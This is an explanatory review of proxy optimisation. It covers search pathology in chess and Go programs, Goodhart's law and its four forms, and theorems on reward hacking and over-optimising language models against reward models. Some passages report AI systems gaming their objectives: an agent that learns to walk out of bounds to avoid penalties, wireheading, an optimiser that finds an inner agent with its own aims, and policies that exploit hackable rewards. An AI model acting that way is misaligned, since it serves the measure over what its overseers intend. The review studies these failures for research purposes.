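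Beal reached the same explanation independently and checked it on the king and pawn against king ending, where the true value of every position is known. With the pawn on the edge of the board, 86% of positions led only to positions of one value (all wins or all draws), compared with roughly 25% if the values had been scattered at random. In his revised model, that much clustering is more than enough to make search beneficial. This is good evidence, although it comes from an ending with only three pieces. Wilson and colleagues report that Pearl thought real games did not have enough similarity to account for the whole effect.

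Pearl's alternative explanation was that chess games can end early. A checkmate in the middle of the tree has an exact value, and deeper searches find more of them. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013, written in the 1980s) tested this idea on Pearl's game, which never ends early. Abramson changed the count of 1s so that it also recognised some boards as already decided, such as those with a complete row of 1s. One player looked ahead while the other saw only the next move, and they played 100 random boards at each search depth. The pathology disappeared in every setting where the plain count had shown it. Recognising decided positions can therefore be enough to prevent pathology, but the test doesn't show that this is what prevents it in chess, where similarity is also present.

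In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek explains why deeper search helps without relying on similarity between positions or early endings. He gave positions real-number values instead of wins and losses, and gave the evaluation the same amount of random noise at every depth. Since each move changes the true value by a limited amount, positions near an even starting point are nearly even, while positions further down the tree can be clearly won or lost. Noise is less likely to make a clear win look like a loss, so errors about who is winning become rarer with depth. In his model, this outweighs the amplification of errors that Beal found.

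Pearl's game is a problem for any simple version of that account, because its evaluation also improves towards the end, yet deeper search still does harm. The two results are compatible if deeper search helps only when the evaluation improves fast enough. According to Nau, Pearl calculated that in games like his the error must fall by more than half with each additional level.

The number of possible scores also matters. Luštrek found that an evaluation with few possible scores soon has only two left, because minimax keeps discarding the highest and lowest values, and the pathology then returns. Chess evaluations have thousands of possible scores. Earlier researchers had concluded that finer scores don't prevent pathology, according to Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, but later simulations found a sharp benefit. The results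 may differ because positions were more alike in some models than in others. Wilson and colleagues cite work in which a modest number of scores was enough when neighbouring positions had related values, but the number required grew exponentially with the number of moves when the values were unrelated.

Whether deeper search makes results worse also depends on what is measured. Wilson and colleagues describe a study by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko of the king and rook against king ending, in which deeper search could make the scores less accurate but improve the choice of move. The evaluation errors were similar for all the positions at the edge of the search, so the positions stayed in the same order. Only decisions affect play, and Nau measured errors in decisions, while Beal's first model measured errors in scores.

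### How much of this happens in real games

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, used one set of simulations to test the main explanations for lookahead pathology, in which searching deeper leads to worse decisions. They then examined two chess endings, the African game of kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a single-player sliding-tile puzzle. Pathology was more common and more severe when positions had more moves, when neighbouring positions were less similar, and when the evaluation function had fewer possible scores.

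All the real games contained some pathology, where searching deeper leads to worse decisions. Zuckerman and colleagues report that study's figures as 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in the chess endings and 19.7% in the 8-puzzle. Deeper search still helped overall in the chess endings. In kalah, pathology persisted throughout the game when positions offered enough moves, but the researchers had altered the rules to give every position the same number of moves. The chess figures come from two endings and can't be extended to the middle of the game, where positions offer more moves but programs also use much finer scores.

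### Monte Carlo tree search

Many newer programs, including the Go program AlphaGo, use *Monte Carlo tree search* instead of plain minimax. The program repeatedly follows a path down the game tree, favouring moves that have a high average score or that it has seldom tried. At the end of each path it evaluates one new position and includes the result in the average score of every position along the path. A setting called the exploration constant controls how strongly the program favours seldom-tried moves.

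Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether this method can also get worse with more search. They generated artificial games in which a player with a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each of the other moves loses the win with a fixed probability, the *critical rate*. The main experiments used 500 games for each combination of settings, with games 50 moves long and 2, 5 or 8 moves available per position. To make the evaluation errors realistic, they drew the scores from the distributions of Stockfish's scores for won and lost chess positions. They then compared accuracy after 10 rounds of search with accuracy after up to 100,000.

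At a critical rate of 1, where every move but one loses, more search eventually made decisions worse for every exploration constant, number of moves per position and evaluation tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 the effect almost disappeared. The original Pearl's game, which could be tested only on small boards, showed little sign of it.

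The pathology can appear even if the program knows the true value of every position it evaluates. With heavy exploration, the search spreads evenly over good and bad moves, and the share of winning positions far below a good move approaches the share far below a bad one, so the two moves' averages converge. The error then comes from the averaging, which is itself a poor proxy for the result of best play. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved this for a critical rate of 1, but the proof requires an exploration constant of about 8,500 for a search of only 1,000 rounds. The problem appeared at much lower settings in their experiments, which are therefore the better guide.

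Many chess positions are unforgiving. Deep Stockfish searches put the critical rate above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of the positions sampled. But chess mixes these with positions where almost any move keeps the result, whereas each artificial game has the same critical rate throughout. The study shows that Monte Carlo search can be pathological, but not whether this ever happens in a real game.

### Two proposed cures

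If taking the highest score causes the problem, a program could instead treat the scores as probabilities and combine them. Suppose the player to move has two options that win with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. Minimax gives the position a value of 0.6. The *product rule*, which Pearl suggested, gives the probability that at least one option wins, 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Nau found that using probabilities in this way removed the pathology from Pearl's game. With 13 moves left, accuracy rose from 62.0% at depth 1 to 67.7% at depth 11, where minimax's accuracy was 52.1%. But over 3,200 games at each depth, the player using probabilities won only between 48% and 54% against a minimax player with the same evaluation. The advantage was large only at certain points in a game, and a player could recover from a mistake if the other player made one later. The rule also assumes that each option wins or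 loses independently of the others, and it rules out alpha-beta pruning, the standard way for minimax to skip moves that cannot affect the result.

Wilson and colleagues introduced *error-minimising minimax*, which keeps the minimax scores but attaches an estimated error to each. The program also evaluates every position directly and, when the search score and the direct score conflict, keeps the one with the smaller estimated error. In their example, a position has a 19% chance of error after search but 10% from direct evaluation, so the program uses the lower figure. This cuts the estimated error at the top of the tree from 17.3% to 9.1%.

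The method did well in tests designed around its assumptions. On 5,000 boards of Pearl's game, with an artificial evaluation that was wrong 20% of the time, Zuckerman and colleagues found that it made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax at depth 7. It also beat minimax at every depth they tried in simplified kalah, using an error rate they had picked by trial and error. But both players searched to the same depth. With equal time, minimax could search deeper by using alpha-beta pruning, and the method has no equivalent way to prune.

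A more basic weakness is that the method treats errors as independent. Zuckerman and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation that is wrong about a position will probably also be wrong about the positions that follow from it. In a fortress, the direct score and the searched score would both wrongly show the side with more pieces winning. The program would then keep the smaller of the two error estimates and treat the wrong score as more reliable.

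### Adding search to a flawed evaluation

Search can help even when the evaluation contains no information. Beal reports that minimax gave useful results when the scores at the end of the search were random numbers. This is probably because the highest of several random numbers tends to be larger when there are more of them. With numbers between 0 and 1, the highest of two averages 0.67 and the highest of ten averages 0.91. A search over random scores therefore favours positions where the program has many moves and the opponent has few. Rosenbloom had to write this preference, known as mobility, into his Othello program by hand.

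The value of extra search depends more on the pattern of an evaluation's errors than on their number. Searching a few half-moves deeper corrects a piece count taken in the middle of an exchange, but even a long search may not help in a fortress, where nearly every position has the same error. Scattered errors can cancel out or compound, depending on how many good moves each player has.

Deeper search is still likely to help in chess as a whole, and the pathological positions are no reason to search less. But because such positions exist, a designer can't count on more computation to repair a particular fault. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend measuring how performance changes with the amount of search in the intended application before relying on more search.

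## Conceptual analysis: four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

A minimax program that picks the highest of several noisy scores tends to pick one that is too high, and the same happens to anyone who ranks options by an imperfect estimate. Manheim and Garrabrant, building on a list Garrabrant drew up in December 2017, describe this as one of four ways optimisation can separate a proxy from its goal. They call the four forms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one form can be useless against another.

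### Regressional: selecting noise along with the goal

Regressional failure needs nothing more than an imperfect proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus random noise:

M = G + N

A high M can come from a high G or a high N, and usually comes from some of each, so selecting for M also selects for N.

Suppose an employer gives a test to 100 candidates, and each score is the sum of the candidate's true ability G and random noise N. G and N are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the top score averages about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5. Ability and noise vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the top score, and the top scorer's expected ability is only about 1.8.

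The test is still useful. An employer who picked at random would get an expected ability of 0, and one who could see ability directly would get 2.5. Selecting from more candidates also improves the result. With 10,000 candidates, the top score averages about 5.4 and the winner's ability about 2.7, so ability has grown along with the gap between score and ability. This pattern, in which results fall short of the scores but keep improving with stronger selection, is the sign of a purely regressional failure.

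*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) therefore goes too far in arguing that optimising a measure, "however weakly", makes people more likely to miss their target. In the employer's case, even picking the higher-scoring of two candidates raises expected ability from 0 to 0.4.

Decision analysts call this effect the *optimizer's curse*. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered analysts who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option falls short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased (right on average). In their illustration, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect a gap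 of that size between the estimate and the result. With 30 such options, the expected gap is about 2.

The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values lie further apart. If one option is far better than the rest, it wins regardless of the noise, so the choice hardly selects for noise. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to that paper replaced some faulty simulation results, but this pattern remained.

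Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst pulls each estimate towards the typical value, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisier. If the typical value is zero and both goal and noise are normal, the corrected estimate is

M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(N))

For the employer the fraction is one half, so a score of 3.5 becomes an estimate of about 1.8, which removes the predictable disappointment. The employer still hires the same person, because halving every score leaves the order unchanged. The correction can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. A score of 4 from a hasty interview with noise variance 4 shrinks to 0.8, while a score of 3 from a careful test with noise variance 1 shrinks only to 1.5 and now ranks higher.

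Demski and Garrabrant give a case where the correction removes nearly all the noise. True values are standard normal, and each score is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A score of 10.3 almost certainly belongs to an option worth 0.3, since an option worth 20.3 is practically impossible. A score of −9 belongs to an option worth 1, so it is the better choice despite its far lower score. They add that the calculation is often too hard to carry out. It also works only if the analyst's assumptions about the true values are accurate enough.

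### Extremal: a pattern that breaks down at high scores

A proxy with no noise at all can still fail if selection pushes the system beyond the ordinary cases where the proxy tracked the goal. The earlier example of a formula fitted to a narrow range of past cases was an extremal failure. A more sharply curved version, with *x* as the proxy, shows what happens past the peak:

G = *x* − 0.1*x*²

| Proxy *x* | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
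|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal G | 0.475 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 | −7.5 |

As the proxy increases from 0 to 1, the goal rises almost in proportion. Above 5, further increases in the proxy lower the goal. At 10 the whole gain is gone, and above 10 the result is worse than doing nothing.

The sign of extremal failure is a goal that peaks and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. Detecting it requires measuring the goal at high proxy scores, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that weak optimisation may not reveal it. The Bayesian correction doesn't help if it is based on records from the low end of the range. An analyst who fits a straight line to cases between 0 and 1 would shrink each score by less than a tenth and still recommend the largest *x* available.

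In this example one formula holds throughout, and the analyst's version of it is too simple. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from a *change in regime*, where the relation itself changes beyond some boundary. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design speed. A rule that predicts damage from the gauge's readings could be perfectly accurate in ordinary weather and fail in a storm.

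The obvious remedy is to optimise less, and Demski and Garrabrant describe a formal version called *quantilisation*. The optimiser takes a source of options that there is reason to trust on average, keeps the top fraction *f* by score, and picks one at random. If the average error of the scores across the whole source is at most *c*, the expected overestimate of the chosen option is at most *c*/*f*.

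Suppose a marking rule gives one essay in a thousand 50 marks too many and marks the rest correctly, and that the overmarked essays always rank highest. The average error across all essays is 0.05 marks. An essay picked at random from the top 10% has a 1 in 100 chance of being overmarked, so the expected overestimate is 0.5 marks. For the top 1% it is 5 marks, and for the top 0.1%, where every essay is overmarked, it is 50.

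With this method, a designer still has to find a trustworthy source and estimate *c*. Demski and Garrabrant also think designers may be tempted to select harder because doing so seems to improve performance, even though the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning.

### Causal: forcing the proxy up

Causal failure happens when someone raises a proxy in a way that has no effect on the goal. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, umbrellas and rain are correlated because dark clouds bring rain and also lead people to carry umbrellas, but carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain.

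Suppose a pupil's interest in reading affects both how many library books they borrow and how well they do in a reading test, but borrowing itself has no effect on the test result. Interest is standard normal, and borrowing and test results each equal interest plus independent noise with variance 1. A pupil who chooses to borrow 2 units more than average has an expected interest of 1, and so an expected test result of 1. If the school instead makes a randomly chosen pupil borrow that much, the expected result is 0.

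A teacher can therefore use the link to pick a reading team from borrowing records, but does not benefit from it by setting a borrowing quota. This difference between selecting by the proxy and raising it directly identifies the form. A designer can test for it by raising the proxy in some randomly chosen cases and checking whether the goal improves too. If it doesn't, the designer can still use the proxy to choose among existing cases, or can work on what produces the goal.

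Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three ways a person can break the link between a metric and its goal. The person can set the metric directly, as a teacher does by altering grades; change a step that lies between the goal and the metric; or act on a cause that the two share. Acting on a shared cause need not do any harm at first. A teacher who trains general test-taking skills may raise results on two tests, but the pupils then differ less in those skills, so one test becomes a poorer guide to the other.

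Someone who understands the causes can still make this mistake. A builder with an accurate map of wind speeds can put so many windmills in the windiest place that they slow the wind there and make the map inaccurate.

### Adversarial: someone else exploits the proxy

In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying one cent for each rat's tail. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) recount how residents handed in thousands of tails, rats without tails appeared around the city, and some people began to breed rats for the money. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

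In the adversarial form, the proxy fails because of another agent whose goals differ from those of the person using it. The other agent need not be rewarded for high scores. Suppose a shop's buyer judges products by their quality plus the appeal of their packaging, and a wholesaler wants to sell goods with high profit margins. Packaging and margin are unrelated at first. The wholesaler then offers high-margin goods only in attractive packaging and low-margin goods only in plain packaging. The buyer still prefers attractive packaging, and so now favours high-margin goods. This simplifies a model by Manheim and Garrabrant, in which the agent selects for its own goal multiplied by the error in the other party's proxy.

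Such a proxy typically works until others learn about it, after which someone benefits when it fails. Demski and Garrabrant point out that advance testing may miss the problem because an adversary has a reason to wait until the tests are over. They also note that the adversary can arise inside the optimiser, since a search through a rich enough space of programs may find one that pursues its own aims.

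Remedies have to address the other agent's incentives. A designer can reward something harder to fake, rely on people who want the goal anyway, or hide the criteria. In a commentary on John and colleagues' article, Haig argued that students can game explicit marking criteria far more easily than a judgement they can't foresee. But outsiders find it harder to check whether an unstated judgement was fair.

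### Sorting the failures from board games

Most of the Othello and chess failures have a closest match among the four forms.

| Failure | Closest form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax takes the highest of several randomly wrong scores | Regressional | The highest score tends to include a lucky error |
| Stockfish scores the Penrose position by its material lead | Extremal | Extra pieces help only if they can get out and attack |
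| AlphaZero's network misjudges that position before practising on similar ones | Extremal | Its earlier games had probably included nothing like it |
| Mimura takes a corner and loses to Cerf | Causal | The move gained the corner but gave Cerf two sides and another corner |
| Petrosian, and later the leading programs, take the queen that Hazai offers | Extremal and adversarial | The exchange leads to a fortress, and an opponent set it up |

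Hazai's queen offer fits two forms, one describing how the proxy failed and the other explaining why it failed at that point. Material stopped predicting the result once Black could seal the board, and the position arose because a player with the opposite goal offered a queen that a player counting pieces would accept. Better evaluation of blocked positions would have dealt with both problems. The Moor's early lead in discs is ambiguous for a different reason, since a single game can't show whether flipping discs does no good in general or does harm only in excess.

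Inoue's win against Iago may only look adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires an agent who acts on knowledge of the proxy, and a world champion could have reached the same positions just by playing well.

Board games also fit poorly with the order Demski and Garrabrant suggest, in which regressional failure appears first as optimisation gets stronger, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial failure. In a game, an opponent is present from the first move, and the Penrose position would mislead a program that looks only one move ahead. The order is more plausible where adversaries need time to notice the proxy and respond to it.

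### Objections to the classification

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critique of Garrabrant's original list, argues that the regressional form isn't Goodhart's law, because the law concerns a measure that gets worse when people target it. In the employer's case, each extra point of test score predicts half a point of ability, both at the top of the range and in the middle. The critique concedes, as a technicality, that the correlation between score and ability is usually lower within a selected group, because its members' scores are so similar.

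The objection is correct about Goodhart's law, and it also applies under Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition of a Goodhart effect, which requires the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. But an employer who expects the top scorer to be as good as the score suggests will still be disappointed, so the error belongs in a list of practical mistakes, whatever it is called.

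The same critic objects that the adversarial form describes who is acting, while the others describe statistical or causal relations, so nobody can show that the four forms are separate or that they cover every case. The critic came to accept this as probably the best anyone can do. Manheim concedes more in his reply, citing later work in which he found that every multi-agent failure is fundamentally a single-agent failure caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. If so, "adversarial" identifies who broke the link between proxy and goal but not how, which is why Hazai's offer needed two labels.

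Some failures don't fit clearly into any of the four categories. The critique mentions an agent that a programmer was training to navigate a room. The agent often lost points, seldom gained any, and could end the episode without penalty by walking out of bounds, so it learned to do that. According to the critique, a scoring rule can rank the best behaviour correctly and still lead a learner away from it, because of the scores the learner receives while learning. Demski and Garrabrant are unsure how to classify *wireheading*, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal. They suggest that it could be extremal, causal or a fifth form.

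A bigger weakness is that the forms are much easier to assign after a failure than before one. From records of *x* between 0 and 1, a designer can barely judge whether the goal will peak at 5, at 50 or never, so knowing that extremal failure exists isn't enough to decide when to stop. The numerical examples prove that each mechanism is possible but can't show how common it is, because whoever invents an example also chooses the formula.

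Firmer predictions need assumptions about the errors. For example, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether over-optimising is merely useless or harmful depends on how often very large errors occur. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, builds on an earlier framework of causal diagrams but classifies the causes differently, by structure, function and randomness.

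### Proxy failure in biology and institutions

John and colleagues look for a single mechanism behind cases as different as rat tails, school tests and addiction. In their account, a *regulator* pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to a proxy. The agents need not be people or have intentions. In addiction, the regulator is the brain's system for prioritising behaviour, the proxy is the dopamine signal, and the agents are neural representations that compete for influence. A drug raises the signal directly, so drug-seeking grows stronger even as the person's wellbeing declines.

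Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal. Rewarding the proxy then favours the easiest ways of raising it and draws effort away from anything that serves only the goal. A school that depends on test results has a reason to drill test questions and to drop material the test doesn't cover.

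John and colleagues sort Manheim and Garrabrant's four forms into two groups. Regressional and extremal failures are mistakes of inference, while causal and adversarial failures are problems of control, in which acting on the proxy changes the world. They treat adversarial failure as a special case of causal failure, which agrees with Manheim's reply to the critique. They also suggest that extremal failure is arguably a general version of regressional failure for curved relations. Merging those two loses a useful distinction, because the curve *x* − 0.1*x*² involves no noise and the practical advice differs. Under regressional failure the employer should still hire the top scorer, while under extremal failure an optimiser of *x* should stop at 5.

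John and colleagues' account does better at predicting where proxies will hold up. A sales department that judges its staff by the number of calls may get many short calls and few sales. But if the department answers to management for its revenue, and the firm goes bankrupt without profits, somebody has a strong reason to fix the measure. Proxies should therefore diverge most from their goals where the regulator faces no such pressure. This is plausible, but John and colleagues support it with examples rather than a test, and acknowledge that it is unclear what a formal model of their mechanism would look like.

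The journal published 20 commentaries with the article, and several disputed whether particular examples were failures at all. Nonacs argued that a peahen makes no mistake by preferring a showy male, because her sons will inherit his attractiveness. Pernu noted that addiction counts as a success for the dopamine system. John and colleagues replied that failure always depends on which goal the observer assigns to the system. This makes the biological cases weaker evidence than the chess ones, where the programmer can state the goal.

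Moldoveanu proposed that proxies fail because agents understand the task better than the regulator does. John and colleagues agreed that this is often true, but argued that proxies can fail without it because blind selection can find the same weaknesses. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues recommended using several different proxies and revising them over time. John and colleagues replied that any consistent way of combining proxies produces a single score again, with the same kind of risk, although one proxy's weaknesses may offset another's. Shannon's chess evaluation combines proxies in this way, adding mobility and pawn structure to material.

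In response to the commentaries, John and colleagues also distinguished *open* failure, where the proxy was poor to begin with, from *closed* failure, where optimisation makes it worse. Relying more on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to do harm in a closed one. The employer's noisy test is an open failure, and testing more candidates helps. The bounty on rat tails was a closed failure. Chess fortresses are harder to classify because the material count was inaccurate for them before any program maximised it, but maximising it can also lead a program into a fortress, as Hazai's queen offer shows.

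## Mathematical results: when more optimisation helps, stalls or harms

The employer who picked the top scorer always gained by testing more candidates, because ability and noise both followed a normal distribution. With other kinds of error, the gain can stop or turn into a loss. Several theorems show which of these happens under different assumptions about how the proxy goes wrong.

### Error added to the goal

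El-Mhamdi and Hoang model the proxy score as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, as in the employer's test. They keep only the top fraction α of options by proxy score and study what happens to the goal as α shrinks. In most of their results the error is independent of the goal, so good and bad options are equally likely to get a lucky score.

In the normal case, let G have mean 0 and variance 1, and let ξ have mean 0 and variance ε². An option that scores *m* and is truly worth *g* must have an error of *m* − *g*, so the probability density of that combination is proportional to

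exp(−*g*²/2 − (*m* − *g*)²/2ε²)

As a function of *g*, this is another bell curve. It peaks where *g* = (*m* − *g*)/ε², and solving for *g* gives the expected goal, which matches Smith and Winkler's corrected estimate:

E[G | M = *m*] = *m*/(1 + ε²)

The fraction 1/(1 + ε²), one half for the employer, doesn't depend on how high the score already is.

The correlation between score and goal still weakens among the selected options because their scores are so similar. For the employer, it is 0.71 across all candidates, 0.30 within the top 1% and 0.22 within the top 0.01%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. Average ability rises from 1.9 in the top 1% to 2.8 in the top 0.01%, so a weak correlation among top scorers is not enough to show that selection has stopped working.

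The outcome changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of large values falls more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Suppose half the options are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and someone keeps only those scoring above a threshold. The table shows the share of kept options that are worth 1. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1. The exponential error exceeds *x* with probability e^(−*x*), and the heavy-tailed power-law error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³ for *x* above 1.

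| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

To score 10, a worthless option needs an error of 10 and a good one needs an error of 9. Under the normal distribution, the larger error is about 15,000 times rarer, so nearly every option that scores 10 is good. Under the power law, it is only 1.4 times rarer. Extreme scores in that case are almost entirely error, and harder selection moves the share of good options back towards the 50% that random choice would give.

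El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when over-optimising a proxy is useless, because its correlation with the goal is near zero among the top scores, and *strong* when over-optimising is harmful, because that correlation is negative. For a goal distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, they prove that exponentially distributed error gives the weak form and power-law error gives the strong form. If the goal also follows a power law and has a heavier tail than the error, extreme scores mostly reflect the goal and the correlation approaches 1. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, the correlation turns negative, though sometimes only under very strong selection. In one of their calculations, it turned negative only once selection had reached about one option in four million.

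They also suggest that if the correlation across all options is ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is the top half or so at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures come from the case of bounded goals with heavy-tailed errors. A designer who applied them to normal errors would give up selection that helps.

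### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is often implausible. If raters are fooled by confident wrong answers, the size of the error depends on how good the answer is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit as optimisation increases, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. The worst options there have the heaviest-tailed errors, so they get the most extreme scores.

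Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more generally. When goal and error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, the expected goal among options scoring above a high threshold *m* is approximately

*m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the goal rises by 0.67 per point of score if the two are independent, 0.63 if *c* = 0.25 and 0.75 if *c* = −0.25. The term *a* + *c* is the covariance between goal and proxy, so in the jointly normal case, selecting harder on any proxy that is positively correlated with the goal keeps raising the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the *benign* form, in which the correlation among selected options vanishes but the goal still approaches its maximum.

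Their heavy-tailed example has a much worse outcome. The goal cannot fall below zero, and large errors occur mainly when it is close to zero, so selecting for the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. In this example a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, because the goal has to be closer to zero before an error of a given size becomes likely. When errors are independent of the goal, though, a heavier tail does more damage.

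The two papers also define "strong" and "weak" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call the law strong only if the goal goes to its minimum, and weak if the expected goal merely stays below its maximum. With an evenly spread goal and independent power-law error, the law is strong by the 2024 definition, because the goal falls as selection increases, but weak by the 2025 definition, because the goal falls only to its original average.

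### Penalties for moving away from a starting model

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. The standard penalty is a multiple of the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model. Developers use the penalty because they hope the reward model is accurate near the outputs it was trained on.

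Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model's outputs score above *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A new model could behave as before, except that one output in *t* now scores above *t*. Outputs above *t* score 1.5*t* on average, so this adds about 1.5 points to the average score. The KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.08 for *t* = 100 and 0.002 for *t* = 10,000, so the model can get the same gain with very little divergence by choosing rarer and more extreme outputs. If those scores are high because of error, true quality doesn't change. Under an exponential tail, the same change produces a divergence of 0.94 for *t* = 100 and about 1 for *t* = 10,000, so choosing rarer outputs doesn't reduce the divergence.

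The theorem shows that such models exist, but it does not show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues point out that a designer can rule them out by capping the reward, but a cap is harmful when the goal itself is heavy-tailed. Capping a trading program's rewards, for example, would remove its incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

When the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, Kwa and colleagues conclude instead that relaxing the penalty raises the goal without limit, provided the goal has no upper bound. This result is safest to apply to errors with tails thinner than exponential, such as normal errors. An exponential error also counts as light-tailed, but under a weak enough penalty a model can still raise its score without limit through the error alone. Kwa and colleagues assume tails thinner than exponential in a parallel result about selecting outputs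 above a threshold.

Whether the error is independent of the goal matters as much as how heavy its tail is. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normally distributed, and the proxy has a normal error for options worth between −1 and 1 but no error for the rest. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from options in that range. As selection on the proxy gets stronger, the average goal value levels off at 1 (they give the limit as 0) instead of rising forever, even though every error is light-tailed and averages zero.

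Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and, for one of them, 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Outputting the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. This is fair evidence against the catastrophic case for those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. In training experiments, however, quality eventually drops when developers optimise too hard against a reward model. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the goal.

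### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also do harm when it contains no random error. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a designer who values several things that compete for limited resources, and an optimiser whose proxy covers only some of them. If the optimiser settles on a final state, everything the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the optimiser could still raise the proxy by moving resources from an omitted item to a measured one.

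Suppose a school divides 100 teaching hours between tested and untested subjects. The timetable's true value is the square root of the tested hours plus the square root of the untested hours, so each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before. The proxy is the number of tested hours.

| Tested hours | Untested hours | True worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
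| 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Moving hours to tested subjects helps pupils at first because the school had neglected those subjects. Beyond 50 hours, each extra hour moved does more harm than good, and above 80 the pupils are worse off than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the harm has no limit if two conditions hold. Any change to the world must become impossible or bad if taken far enough, and at least one omitted item must be able to fall low enough. The first condition usually holds when returns diminish or each further gain takes more resources. In the school example, the total worth never drops below 10, but it would fall without limit if it were a sum of logarithms instead of square roots. If an hour were worth the same in every subject, the total worth would stay at 100 and the omission would do no harm.

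They suggest two remedies. The optimiser can hold the omitted items constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain, but this is hard when nobody has listed them. Or the designer can keep updating the proxy to cover whatever currently adds the most value for the resources it uses. This guarantees improvement if the optimiser wastes nothing and doesn't change the world much between updates. If it can waste resources, no proxy guarantees a gain, and the only safe choice is to switch the optimiser off immediately. Updating also requires the designer to notice changes in things the proxy doesn't measure, such as the untested subjects.

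### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy can be safe no matter how anyone optimises it. They compare *policies*, which are rules giving the probability of each action in each situation. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy but lowers the true reward, and *unhackable* if no such switch exists.

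One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between.

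This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic with probability one half scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

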